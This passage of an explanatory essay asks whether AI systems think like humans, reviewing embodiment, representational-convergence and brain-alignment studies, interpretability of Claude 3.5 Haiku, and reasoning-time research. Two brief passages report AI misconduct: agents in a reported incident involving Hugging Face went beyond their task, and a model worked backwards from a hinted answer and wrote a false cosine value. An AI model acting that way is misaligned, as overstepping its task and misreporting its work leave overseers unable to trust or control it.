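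Few machines face all three human limits together. Griffiths describes a human, from an engineer's point of view, as a self-contained system that carries its own power supply and acts in real time on a wide range of tasks. Engineers can usually avoid building anything like that. His best example of a machine that would face our limits is a deep-space probe, which would have little power and a slow, weak connection to Earth. He expects such a probe to have some of our characteristics.

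Treating these limits as a full explanation of human thinking has two problems. First, Griffiths says that all vertebrates share them, yet mice have no writing or schools. The limits may be necessary for a mind like ours, but they are not sufficient, so even the space probe might think in an unfamiliar way. Second, a machine can pick up human habits without having human limits. Textbooks are full of subgoals and worked examples, and a network trained on them may learn to use both. Griffiths's account therefore predicts most about machines that develop without human examples. On language models, he says only that a network may use language about as well as a five-year-old but have learned it in a very different way.

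### Bodies and inherited drives

People learn to think while moving about, handling things and dealing with other people. *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators* (2025) predicts that AI's lack of a body will matter most in spatial reasoning, social understanding and emotion. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that human thinking also develops through shared practices that have norms. For example, a child learns what a promise is partly by breaking one and seeing how a friend reacts.

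In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argues that we think with our whole bodies, including the nerves of the gut, and that only something very like human tissue could produce very human-like thought. Computer scientists often reply that any general-purpose computer can run any computation. Kelly answers that this is true only with unlimited memory and time, and that in real life a slow answer may be useless.

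He is right about the theorem, but his conclusion is too strong. A program that runs at half speed still goes through the same steps. Different hardware makes some methods fast and others slow, which is a reason to expect different methods under time pressure, but not proof that silicon can never use human methods.

Text also conveys a lot of bodily experience second-hand. People who have been blind from birth use colour words sensibly because they have learned them from others. *The Other Mind* (2025) found that language models' judgements about time become more human-like as the models get larger, although the models have no bodily experience of waiting. It also found a matching pattern in human language itself, which may explain part of the likeness. This evidence is stronger for concepts than for skills such as catching a ball, which people can do but can hardly describe.

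The lack of a body probably matters more for motives. Hunger, fear and attachment to children exist because animals without them left fewer descendants. A model trained to predict the next word may describe hunger very well, but nothing in that training makes it hungry. A robot body would not be enough to supply these drives either. A robot might have to monitor its battery, but its designers could decide how much priority it gave to this and could replace any part that broke.

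The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, thinks consciousness is more likely to be a property of living things than of computation. If he is right, a machine could solve a problem by the same steps as a person but feel nothing while doing it, which would be a very large difference between machine minds and ours.

### Aeroplanes and birds

Aeroplanes do not flap their wings, and they fly faster and carry more than any bird. Banerjee (2025) uses this example in *When Planes Fly Better than Birds* to ask whether AI needs to think like humans. Slow neurons and limited memory shaped human thinking, so copying it might mean copying habits a computer doesn't need. Kelly calls what aeroplanes do "alien flying" and expects engineers to invent alien kinds of thinking too.

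The comparison does show that two systems can perform the same function by different means, and that a designer who insisted on feathers would have lost time. But birds and aeroplanes have a good deal in common. The lift on either is

lift = ½ρv²SC

where ρ is the density of the air, v is speed, S is wing area and C depends on the wing's shape and angle. A heavier flyer needs bigger wings or more speed, whether it is a goose or an airliner. A gliding albatross, with its long, narrow, outstretched wings, looks a lot like a glider.

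Animals and machines differ more in how they push themselves forward, because they are made of different materials. An animal could hardly grow a propeller, because the blood vessels and nerves leading to it would twist. Yudkowsky notes that freely rotating wheels are known to have evolved only three times, and one of those wheels is a molecule. Engineers have metal shafts and bearings, so they use propellers. If the same is true of minds, machines and people might share whatever the problem requires and differ wherever their materials make different solutions easy.

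Nobody knows how much of thinking belongs in the first group, because intelligence has no accepted equivalent of the lift equation. Banerjee warns that flight obeys well-understood physical laws, whereas intelligence depends more on goals, values and context. People may disagree about whether a machine has given wise advice in a way they would not about whether an aeroplane has flown.

### Is there a single scale?

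Kelly mainly argues against the idea that minds sit on a ladder, with mice near the bottom, people higher up and machines about to pass people. He compares it to the old belief that evolution is a ladder leading to humans. Squirrels can remember where they left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and nobody has managed to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. Like the intelligence pluralists, Kelly concludes that intelligence has many dimensions, and he also calls the phrase "smarter than humans" meaningless.

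Even if intelligence consists of many separate skills, a machine could be smarter than us by being better at all of them. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, makes this point with baseball. Running, throwing and hitting are separate skills, but every major-league centre fielder is better than the post's author at all three. Being better at everything is a demanding standard, however. If two minds had 20 unrelated abilities and each was equally likely to be better at any one of them, the chance of the first being better at all 20 would be about one in a million. Real abilities are related, and companies try to improve many at once, so a machine's true odds are better than that.

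In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) offer a more careful version of Kelly's view. They accept that general intelligence comes in degrees, but they object to reducing it to one number, as Legg and Hutter's formula does, because equally reasonable weights could give a very different ranking. They expect AI to be "strange intelligence", combining superhuman insight with surprising errors, sometimes within a single subject. If so, neither a silly mistake nor a high IQ score would be good evidence of whether a machine has general ability.

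None of this shows that machines will diverge from us, because a mind can have a hundred dimensions and still match a human on every one. Kelly expects divergence for a separate engineering reason. He claims that no design can be best at everything and that a mind built to do everything will lose to specialised ones. That claim has held up poorly, since Pachocki describes reasoning models that operate computers, carry out research projects and are starting to push the boundaries of science, which is a wide range for one kind of system. Pachocki agrees with Kelly that machine intelligence is not directly comparable to ours, but draws the more worrying conclusion that a machine only has to surpass people in enough abilities to be very useful or very dangerous, even if it stays worse than us at the rest.

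### A different origin

In "An Alien Mind", published in September 2026, Pachocki argues that machines may also differ from humans in their values. He writes that AI is "grown more than designed", meaning that training produces a system whose overall behaviour its engineers cannot fully explain. He argues that because this process is fundamentally different from the one that produced human intelligence, we cannot assume that machines hold human principles by default or extend them to new situations as people would.

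Different origins do not guarantee different results, as the separately evolved intelligence of crows and apes suggests. Pachocki claims only that it isn't safe to assume machine minds will resemble human ones. Training on human text gives a model plenty of exposure to human principles, but he worries about what happens in situations its training did not cover.

His example is an incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents kept to a rule against manipulating people, but they took other actions that went beyond their task and against the spirit of their training. Most people who understood why they should not trick somebody would see that the same reason ruled out other kinds of overstepping. The incident is modest evidence that the agents generalise in an alien way, because it is a single case and people also obey the letter of a rule when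 it suits them.

Pachocki describes another failure, which resembles rationalising in people. A model may start out with well-behaved patterns of thought, he writes, but enough training on very hard objectives can teach it to bend its reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal.

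## Do neural networks come to represent the world as brains do?

Representations are easier to compare than methods or motives, because researchers can read the activity of every unit in a neural network and record some of the activity in a brain. Many studies compare networks with each other. If networks with different designs and training data came to represent things in similar ways, the cause would probably be something outside them, such as the structure of the world, which might have shaped brains too. Other studies compare networks with brains directly.

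### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argued that the representations in AI models are converging. It found that as vision models, which process images, and language models get larger, they measure the distance between items in increasingly similar ways. It proposed that these models are moving towards a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato, who thought that the things we perceive are imperfect copies of ideal forms. According to the hypothesis, a photograph of a dog and a sentence about a dog are partial records of the same thing, and a good enough model of either will recover what they have in common.

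*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) describes two of the reasons to expect neural networks to represent the world as brains do. The first, similar to the contravariance principle, is that each extra task a network has to do rules out some representations. The second is that larger networks more strongly favor simple solutions.

Nobody can compare two networks unit by unit, because the seventh unit in one has no connection with the seventh in the other, and one network may have many more units. Researchers therefore compare how each network arranges the same items. They give the vision model a set of pictures and the language model the captions, and list each item's nearest neighbours in each model, meaning the items with the most similar activity. The score is the average share of neighbours that appear on both lists:

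mKNN = (1/n) Σ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

Here n is the number of items, k is the length of each list, and N_X(i) and N_Y(i) are the lists for item i in models X and Y. In this invented example there are four items and each list has one entry:

| Item | Nearest in the vision model | Nearest in the language model | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Wolf | Cat | No |
| Wolf | Dog | Dog | Yes |
| Cat | Dog | Dog | Yes |
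| Sofa | Cat | Cat | Yes |

Three of the four match, so the score is 0.75. The vision model puts the dog next to the wolf because they look alike, while the language model puts it next to the other pet.

Another common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), uses the similarity of every pair of items, including pairs that are far apart:

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

K and L are the two models' tables of similarities, centred on zero. The numerator multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and the denominator scales the answer to lie between 0 and 1. A high CKA means that the two models arrange the whole set of items similarly, whereas neighbour overlap compares only each item's nearest neighbours.

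### Likeness by chance

Two models with nothing in common will still score above zero by chance. For neighbour overlap, each of the other n − 1 items is equally likely to be on a random list of k, so the expected overlap is k/(n − 1). That is 1/3 in the example above, but only about 0.01 with 1,024 items and lists of 10.

CKA is less well behaved, as Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed. If a layer has thousands of units and the test has only a thousand items, some units in one model will rise and fall together with units in the other by accident. For unrelated representations with d_X and d_Y dimensions, the expected total of these accidental links (the squared covariances) is

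d_X d_Y / (n − 1)

After scaling, the CKA score expected by chance grows roughly in proportion to d/n, the number of dimensions per item. In the comparisons behind the Platonic hypothesis, d/n ranged from 0.19 to 8. Bigger models usually have more dimensions, so their CKA scores would rise with size even if their representations had nothing in common.

Depth causes a similar problem. Researchers don't know which layer of one model corresponds to which layer of another, so they usually compare every pair of layers and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 pairs, and two with 48 layers each give 2,304. The highest of 2,304 chance scores will usually exceed the highest of 144.

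Gröger and colleagues dealt with both problems by shuffling. They kept one model's data as it was and mixed up the items in the other, so that the picture of the dog might go with the caption about the sofa. Any similarity that remains must be due to chance. After many shuffles, they found the score τ that only about 5% of shuffled comparisons exceed, and rescaled the real score s:

calibrated score = max(0, (s − τ) / (1 − τ))

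A raw score of 0.5 with a τ of 0.4 becomes about 0.17. They also corrected for depth by repeating the search for the best pair of layers in every shuffle.

They then recalculated similarity for 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 pictures and captions from Wikipedia. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA, a global measure of similarity, and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlations for other global measures fell similarly, but the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Even among close neighbours, however, distances did not match across models. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also reports a link between performance and similarity only for neighbour overlap.

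Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which is that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods, meaning which items are near which. The name refers to Plato's student Aristotle, who wrote about relations between things. The hypothesis is a weaker version of the Platonic one. Models that match on every distance must also share neighbours, but sharing neighbours still allows them to differ in almost everything else.

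The language models in this test date from about 2023 and are far less capable than those of 2026, so the test is weak evidence of what the strongest systems do. The language and vision models were also not fully independent, because some of the vision models had trained on pictures with captions and others on pictures that people had sorted into categories, though some had learned without labels.

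### Relations and distances

Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) pointed out that the recalculation could not show which of these differences mattered. To separate the two, it used a global measure that ignores distances, based on the minimum spanning tree. If the items were towns, this tree would be the shortest set of roads that connects them all. A tree for n towns always has n − 1 roads, and the score is the share of roads that appear in both models' trees.

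On the same 204 pairs of models, this score survived calibration and generally rose with model size. It also ranked the pairs almost exactly as neighbour overlap did, with a correlation of 0.968. The researchers then gave each shared link a weight that depended on how well the models agreed about its length:

weight = exp(−|log D_X − log D_Y| / t)

D_X and D_Y are the link's lengths in the two models, and a smaller t makes the test stricter. If the lengths differ by 10%, the link counts for 0.91 when t is 1, 0.39 when t is 0.1 and almost nothing when t is 0.01. With t at 0.1, the local score kept 39% of its original value and the global score 35%. With t at 0.01, both kept less than 6%. Some loss was inevitable because the weights can only lower a score, but the rise in scores with model size also flattened out. You et al. concluded that models come to agree on which items are related, both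 locally and globally, but agree much less on how far apart those items are.

The global half of that conclusion is doubtful. The shortest road network links every town to its nearest neighbour, so the tree contains much local information. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *From Plato to Aristotle* that these nearest-neighbour links make up about 88% of the links that models share. The remaining links match more often than chance would predict, but their agreement shows no clear trend as models grow.

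Shi and colleagues also found a problem with calibrating CKA. Choosing the best-matching pair of layers raises the chance level by an amount that depends on the models' internal dimensions, so the correction can remove a trend that would appear at any fixed layer. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correction changed the correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When the researchers compared the middle layers or the last layers instead of searching for the best match, the trend in CKA kept its direction after calibration. Global convergence is therefore still an open question.

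In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), Koepke and colleagues reported that neighbour overlap collapses on larger sets of items unless the lists of neighbours lengthen in proportion. They concluded that models share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse to the test becoming stricter as the set grows. Two models may both place a photograph of a spaniel near other spaniels but differ on which ten of 50,000 spaniels are closest to it. When the lists lengthen in proportion to the set, the overlap stays close to stable.

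The evidence so far supports modest convergence, with more capable models grouping things in increasingly similar ways at a fairly coarse level. This gives the natural abstraction hypothesis some support, since models can share concepts without representing the same distances between them. But it is far from showing that models are approaching one complete representation of reality.

### Models that agree before they answer

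In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) asked whether language models that represent a problem similarly also reason about it similarly. They gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions to 16 models, each with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion adjustable numbers. Most of the analysis covers the 14 smaller models, which form 91 pairs.

The researchers divided each model into two stages by training a simple classifier to predict from a layer's activity whether the model would answer correctly. They took the first layer at which the classifier beat chance as the point of decision. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. Usama and Chang interpret this to mean that the models represent the input similarly but then reason differently.

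The models were also more alike on problems that most of them failed. CKA averaged 0.897 on problems that at most four models solved, and 0.830 on those that at least ten solved. Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Usama and Chang's explanation is that arithmetic has few correct procedures, whereas a science question may have several good ways to reach the answer. This resembles the contravariance principle, but they proposed it after seeing the results and say it needs independent testing.

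In their most awkward result for the Platonic hypothesis, training made models less alike. The average CKA was 0.864 for untrained models, whose internal numbers were still random, and 0.612 for trained ones.

Usama and Chang did not rescale their CKA scores against a shuffled baseline, so accidental similarity probably inflates the absolute values. But accidental similarity can't explain the whole result, because neighbour overlap, which has a very low chance level, was also higher for untrained models (0.592) than for trained ones (0.435). A more likely explanation is that all the models received the same text, since even a random network tends to respond similarly to two passages that share many words. Rescaling against a shuffled baseline would not remove this effect, because shuffling also breaks the connection between the inputs. An untrained baseline is needed to test whether models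 learned to be alike, because a shuffled one tests only whether they are more alike than chance. Comparisons between pictures and captions are less affected, because pictures that look alike need not have captions with the same words.

The drop after the decision is weaker evidence that the models reason differently than it seems. A language model's last layers prepare its next word, and models from different companies divide text into different pieces, so two models could follow the same reasoning and still look different in those layers. The researchers also did not observe the steps of the reasoning.

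### Predicting brain activity from a network

Comparing a network with a brain is harder because researchers can record only part of the brain, and the recordings are noisy. Electrodes in a monkey's brain pick up the firing of individual neurons or small groups. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood flow, which follows brain activity with a delay of several seconds. Electroencephalography (EEG) and magnetoencephalography (MEG) measure electrical and magnetic signals from outside the head. They track rapid changes in brain activity but locate it only roughly.

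The usual method is to predict the recordings from the network. Researchers show the same pictures to a monkey or a person and to the network, and then look for weights that turn the activity z of one network layer into the brain's response y:

ŷ = Wz + b

They choose W and b to minimise

Σ ‖y − ŷ‖² + α‖W‖²

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, so that the formula does not just fit the noise in the recordings. The researchers then predict the responses to pictures they left out of the fitting and correlate these predictions with the real responses. Since a brain does not respond identically to the same picture each time, even a perfect model could not reach a correlation of 1. They therefore divide the correlation by a noise ceiling, an estimate of the highest correlation a model could reach. A correlation of 0.4 with a ceiling of 0.8 counts as 0.5.

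This method tests whether a weighted sum can extract the brain's information from the network. It does not test whether the network's information is also in the brain. A network could represent many things that the monkey does not, and W could give them zero weight, so a network that is mostly unlike a brain could still get a high score.

### Better vision models, worse models of the brain?

In 2013 and 2014, Daniel Yamins and colleagues found that units in networks trained to recognise objects responded to pictures much as neurons do in the inferotemporal cortex, which primates use for the same task. For some years, networks that recognised objects better also predicted the neurons' responses better. Many researchers hoped that engineering progress would produce models of the brain as a by-product.

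According to Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, networks stopped matching brains more closely as they became more accurate. The first of their three tests was Brain-Score, a public ranking of how well networks predict brain recordings. Scores for the inferotemporal cortex improved until networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs. The best networks at that point explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses, and more accurate networks scored lower.

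For the second test, the researchers took hundreds of networks from a public library that covers a decade of computer vision, and used neural recordings from monkeys that had looked at different parts of the same picture. Of these, 111 networks were as accurate as people and four were more accurate. One of those four, EVA-02 (2023), predicted the neurons' activity no better than MobileNetV3 (2019).

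The third test compared the parts of a picture that people and networks rely on. In an online game called ClickMe, people highlighted the regions that they thought would help a pupil recognise an object. For each network, the researchers calculated which pixels most influenced its decision. The best-matching network accounted for about half of the variation in what people highlighted, but the match fell steeply as networks became more accurate and began to use backgrounds, textures and even watermarks. This is the clearest sign that some networks improved by becoming less like us, although the test compares methods more than representations.

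Linsley and colleagues also reversed the trend by training networks to recognise objects using the same parts of an image that people rely on. These networks predicted activity in the inferotemporal cortex better. So a neural network can learn to see more like a person, but training on pictures from the internet doesn't reliably produce this result.

### The case for convergent evolution

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment between Brains and AI*, reached almost the opposite conclusion after comparing 594 vision models and 36 language models with fMRI scans of four people who had each viewed thousands of photographs. The vision models processed the photographs and the language models processed captions. The researchers calculated CKA between each model and 180 regions of the cortex, then averaged the scores for the best-matching 5% of regions.

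Better models matched the brain more closely. The correlation between performance and brain alignment was 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision models, so performance accounts for a little over a quarter of the variation in brain alignment among vision models. Shen and colleagues compare this convergence to the separate evolution of similar eyes in octopuses and vertebrates.

They also followed some models through training. The vision models reached about 85% of their final alignment after a fifth of their training, while their accuracy improved more gradually. In the language models, alignment was stable after about a tenth of the training, when scores on two tests were only around half of their maximum. The researchers suggest that brain-like representations may be a necessary step towards high performance. But their early appearance does not show that they are necessary, since a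 network learns many things early. Also, in the middle layers of the language models, alignment fell after the first tenth of training while performance kept rising.

The paper describes no shuffled baseline, so model width may have contributed to the trend. Width probably had a smaller effect here than in the comparison of vision and language models, because there were almost 25,000 photographs per person instead of 1,024. The analogy with eyes is also weak, because these models learned from human photographs and text, whereas octopuses evolved their eyes independently of vertebrates.

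### A plateau

*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) is the largest study of how models' likeness to the brain changes with scale. It used over 600 vision models and eight sets of brain recordings, three from electrodes in macaques and five from people in fMRI, EEG or MEG experiments. Most of the models belong to a collection in which the amount of data, network size and computing power vary systematically, which makes it easier to tell what causes a change in likeness.

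They fitted curves of this form:

S = E − A(X + 10^λ)^−α

S is the alignment with the brain and X is the amount of data, computation or network size. The other letters are constants, and E is the level that S approaches as X grows. On every set of recordings, alignment rose and then levelled off. Adding training data raised alignment more than enlarging the network did.

Design mattered mainly when training was short. After very little training, CORnet-S, a network that imitates some of the brain's visual wiring, predicted brain activity well, while vision transformers, a more general design, did badly. With more data the gap narrowed, and some transformers overtook CORnet-S. The designs converged in the sense that they ended up with similar scores, but networks with the same score may still capture different parts of the brain's response.

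Training on brain recordings raised the scores further, but only slightly. For one small transformer, average alignment rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while accuracy at recognising objects fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. All five networks in the study showed the same trade-off, so the most brain-like solution seems to be not quite the most accurate one.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Brain data | Measure | Result as vision models improve |
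|---|---|---|---|
| Linsley and colleagues | Neurons in monkeys, and people's choices of image regions | Prediction of responses, and match between maps | Likeness rises, then falls |
| Shen and colleagues | fMRI from four people | CKA with the best-matching brain regions | Likeness rises, more slowly at the top |
| Gokce and colleagues | Eight sets from macaques and people | Prediction of responses | Likeness rises, then levels off |

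Some of the disagreement comes from how the researchers summarised their results. Shen and colleagues calculated one correlation across all their models, while Linsley and colleagues looked for a turning point among the models with the highest alignment at each level of accuracy. Both groups could be right about the same data. For example, if six models had accuracies of 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90%, and alignment scores of 20, 30, 40, 50, 48 and 46, the correlation between accuracy and alignment would be 0.88, even though alignment falls once accuracy passes 70%.

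The scaling study's curve has a similar limitation. With positive constants, it can rise and flatten but never fall, so a small decline among the largest models would look like scatter around a plateau. A real difference may remain, because the study also checked its curves against models from the public library that Linsley and colleagues used, and those models levelled off as predicted.

Scores also depend on the type of recording and the amount of data. An fMRI signal combines the activity of many neurons, so a network could match it broadly while failing to predict individual cells. Gokce and colleagues found that scores rise steadily as researchers use more pictures to fit the weights, even though the network stays the same. A score of 0.5 therefore depends partly on the length of the experiment and doesn't mean that the network is half like a brain.

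Most studies also pick whichever layer matches a brain region best, which can hide differences elsewhere in the network. Baghel, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?*, compared every layer of eight vision models with EEG recordings from ten people. Six were convolutional networks, which combine information from neighbouring parts of a picture, and two were transformers. Both kinds predicted the EEG about equally well in their early and middle layers, but in the deepest layers the convolutional networks' predictions became much worse while the transformers' stayed good. The decline occurred even in CORnet-S, a convolutional network whose layers are named after areas of the visual cortex. The study is small, with only two transformers, and their advantage depended on keeping the activity for each patch of the picture separate instead of averaging it.

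In all three larger studies, once networks recognise objects well, their likeness to brains grows more slowly, if at all. The findings differ on whether it then falls. Either way, vision models have kept improving without becoming much more like brains, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that ability and likeness keep rising together.

### Language models and the brain

The evidence for language is less clear. López-Cardona and colleagues reviewed 25 fMRI studies of language models, 22 of which predicted brain activity from a model, much as the vision studies do. Several found that larger models make better predictions. In one, by Richard Antonello and colleagues, accuracy rose with the logarithm of model size, so each doubling in size improved accuracy by roughly the same amount.

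A larger model also gives researchers more numbers to predict from, which can improve predictions regardless of what the numbers represent. To test this, Lin and colleagues measured how much better trained models did than untrained ones of the same size and design. By that measure, the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed. This is the width problem in a different measure. In another study in the review, Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words, about as many as a child might encounter, matched the brain almost as well as models trained on billions. Further training made them better at predicting text but no more like a brain.

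The review concludes that the evidence supports the Platonic hypothesis, though it accepts that model size and performance do not fully explain the match. That conclusion is generous, given Lin and colleagues' result. The likeness does seem real, because a match remains in the brain's language regions even after researchers control for individual words and for how well the model predicts the next word. But training on human writing would probably produce some likeness even if the hypothesis were false.

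### From similar representations to similar thinking

If future studies settle the technical disputes and find that a network and a brain arrange a million photographs in exactly the same way, then the same distinctions would be available to both. Anyone who knew which photographs a person finds similar could predict which ones the network would group together. That would be a substantial discovery about how the world, or the task, shapes any system that learns from it.

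We would still not know what the representations are about. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A pattern of brain activity may occur whenever someone sees a dog, but also when they see a horse in poor light. If the pattern means whatever causes it, it means "dog or badly lit horse", and the person who sees the horse has not made a mistake. To say that it means "dog" and is sometimes wrong, we need to know what the pattern is for, which depends on how the rest of the system uses it.

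If every boat in a set of photographs is on water, a network that detects water and a person who recognises boats will group the photographs identically, and every similarity measure will give them a perfect score. The difference will appear only with a photograph of a boat out of water, such as one on a trailer.

Philosophers have often tied the purpose of a representation to evolution, which would mean that a network's activity could not represent anything. Landau and Keren prefer Nicholas Shea's view that a system can also acquire such purposes by learning from success and failure. On that view, a trained network may well have representations in the full sense, but comparing patterns of activity is not enough to identify them.

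A system may also contain information that it does not use. In experiments by Usama and Chang, a classifier trained on one model's activity predicted whether a different model would answer correctly 66% of the time, only slightly better than the 62.9% it would have scored by always predicting the more common outcome. When the researchers removed the part of the activity that carried this information, only between 1.5% and 5.5% of the models' answers changed, so the information the models shared had little effect on what they did. The 1.5% figure comes from five problems, the only ones that all 14 models had solved.

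Low internal similarity doesn't prove that two systems think differently, any more than high similarity proves that they think alike. Lukas Braun and colleagues proved in 2025, for a simple class of networks, that how similar two networks are internally can be unrelated to how similar their computations are.

Landau and Keren recommend finding out which parts of a network use a representation, and for what. Researchers can do this by changing a chosen pattern of activity and seeing what happens to the network's answer. They can repeat the experiment thousands of times on identical copies of the model, but they have no comparable way to change one thought in a human brain and repeat the experiment.

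## Do language models solve problems the way people do?

Researchers can follow some of the steps between a question and its answer by changing chosen patterns of activity inside a language model. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the main results in plain language, and the company's online research journal, Transformer Circuits Thread, has the full account. The researchers looked for features, which are patterns of activity that respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. They then worked out which features influence which others.

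### Adding 36 and 59

Children learn to add 36 and 59 from right to left. Six and 9 make 15, so they write down the 5, carry the 1, and then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to add them without written working, it used two routes at the same time. On the rough route, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92. On the exact route, features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 led to one for a sum ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The rough route can therefore be wrong by as much as 4 without changing the answer, and the model doesn't need to carry a digit.

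The researchers asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But when they traced the sum again in this longer conversation, they found the same two routes. According to Anthropic, the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without such help.

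This is a fairly small difference in method. People memorise single-digit sums too, and many estimate when they add in their heads. They also give confident accounts of their own thinking that turn out to be wrong.

More surprisingly, the model also uses the exact route when writing a journal reference. The feature for adding 6 and 9 became active just before the model had to write the year in a reference to volume 36 of *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so adding the volume number to 1959 gives 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model wrote 1998 instead. A person who needed the year would probably remember it or look it up.

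In other tasks, the model took steps that a person might well take:

| Task | What the researchers changed | How the answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Name the capital of the state that contains Dallas | Replaced "Texas" with "California" | From Austin to Sacramento |
| Finish a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it" | Removed "rabbit" before the second line began | The last word went from "rabbit" to "habit" |
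| Choose one more symptom to ask a pregnant patient about | Suppressed preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy | From disturbed vision to loss of appetite |

The model identified the state before the city, chose a rhyme before writing the line that led up to it, and inferred a probable diagnosis that nobody had mentioned. But when a prompt made it spell "bomb" from the first letters of four words, it produced each letter separately and did not represent the whole word until it had written it. The same model can evidently use human-like steps for some tasks and unfamiliar ones for others.

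The tracing captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts, and a researcher needs a few hours to understand each result, so Anthropic may have missed steps of either kind. The model also did most of these tasks without the long written reasoning that newer models produce.

A model's written reasoning is not always a reliable record of how it solved a problem. When the researchers asked for the square root of 0.64, the model's working mentioned the square root of 64, and the tracing confirmed that it had used this step. They also asked it to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5, and hinted that the answer was 4. The model could not calculate the cosine, so it worked backwards from the hint, as a pupil who has seen the answer might, and wrote that the cosine was 0.8.

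### Problems that take longer

Researchers can also compare how much work each problem takes for people and for models. Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues gave people and reasoning models the same problems, which fell into seven types. The easiest were sums, and the hardest were puzzles that required inferring a rule from pairs of coloured grids. According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, the researchers timed people to the millisecond but counted tokens for the models, because a model's speed depends largely on its hardware. An earlier version of the study, *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, covered four types of reasoning.

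Problems that took people longer also took the models more tokens. For one of the models, DeepSeek-R1, *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.97 between average human time and average token count across the seven kinds of problem. Among problems of the same kind, the correlation averaged 0.57, and *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) gives a range of 0.34 to 0.89. The 0.97 is less impressive than it looks because it comes from only seven points, and almost any solver would spend more effort on a grid puzzle than on a sum. The 0.57 is more informative, and it means that one measure accounts for about a third of the variation in the other.

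The study started an argument in the journal that published it. Dujmović argued that two systems can behave alike without sharing a mechanism. A bird and a car, for example, both take longer to cover a longer distance, but they move by different means. Vankov and colleagues found that changing a model's effort setting made little difference to its accuracy on five of six tasks, and that it wrote at length even about 2 + 2. They suspected that the models had simply learned how much to write. De Varda and colleagues replied that the match was real and needed an explanation, but accepted that it did not show that people and models use the same algorithm. In Richardson and colleagues' terms, the match is evidence of more than weak equivalence, because it goes beyond the answers, but it falls well short of strong equivalence.

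Hu and Wang tested whether the match depends on the effort setting by running two OpenAI models on six kinds of problem at low, medium and high effort. The correlations with human times hardly changed, but on many of the tasks neither did the amount the models wrote. Hu and Wang acknowledge that they could not learn much about the match from a setting that had no effect on length, so this part of their study is weak.

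Their arithmetic results are better evidence. They compared easier and harder sums in four ways, such as two numbers against three, or sums with and without carrying. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the models wrote more for the harder sums, just as people take longer over them. The 48 are 16 comparisons repeated at three effort settings, but such a consistent result would be unlikely by chance even with 16. Carrying slowed people down when the sums were in digits but had no clear effect when they were in words, and the larger model showed the same pattern. So a reasoning model that writes out its working may carry as we do, even though Claude 3.5 Haiku did not when it added without writing out the steps. The length of the working does not prove this, because other differences between the sums could also make it longer.

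Training also matters. Hu and Wang describe earlier work in which smaller models learned to imitate the written working of reasoning models. The smaller models still produced long chains of thought, but their average correlation with human times was only 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the models they imitated. The match therefore seems to come partly from learning from rewards, not just from copying the way people write, though the models that learned from rewards were first trained on a great deal of human writing.

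In *Human-like learning in reasoning models*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues compare a reasoning model with people who had learned new games during fMRI scans. They compare how the two played and test how well the model predicts the people's brain activity. Brain activity is a stricter test than response time, which also includes the time people spend reading the question and pressing a button.

### Knowing when to stop

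Two solvers can agree about which problems are hard and still respond differently to them. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, reanalysed the data that de Varda and colleagues had released, and compared successful and failed attempts at the same problem. The analysis used this equation:

log t = βc + β_M cM + problem + solver

Here t is the length of an attempt, c is 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed, and M is 1 for a model and 0 for a person. The last two terms account for problems that take everyone longer and solvers that are slower or wordier than others. β_M measures how much the relationship between success and length differs between models and people.

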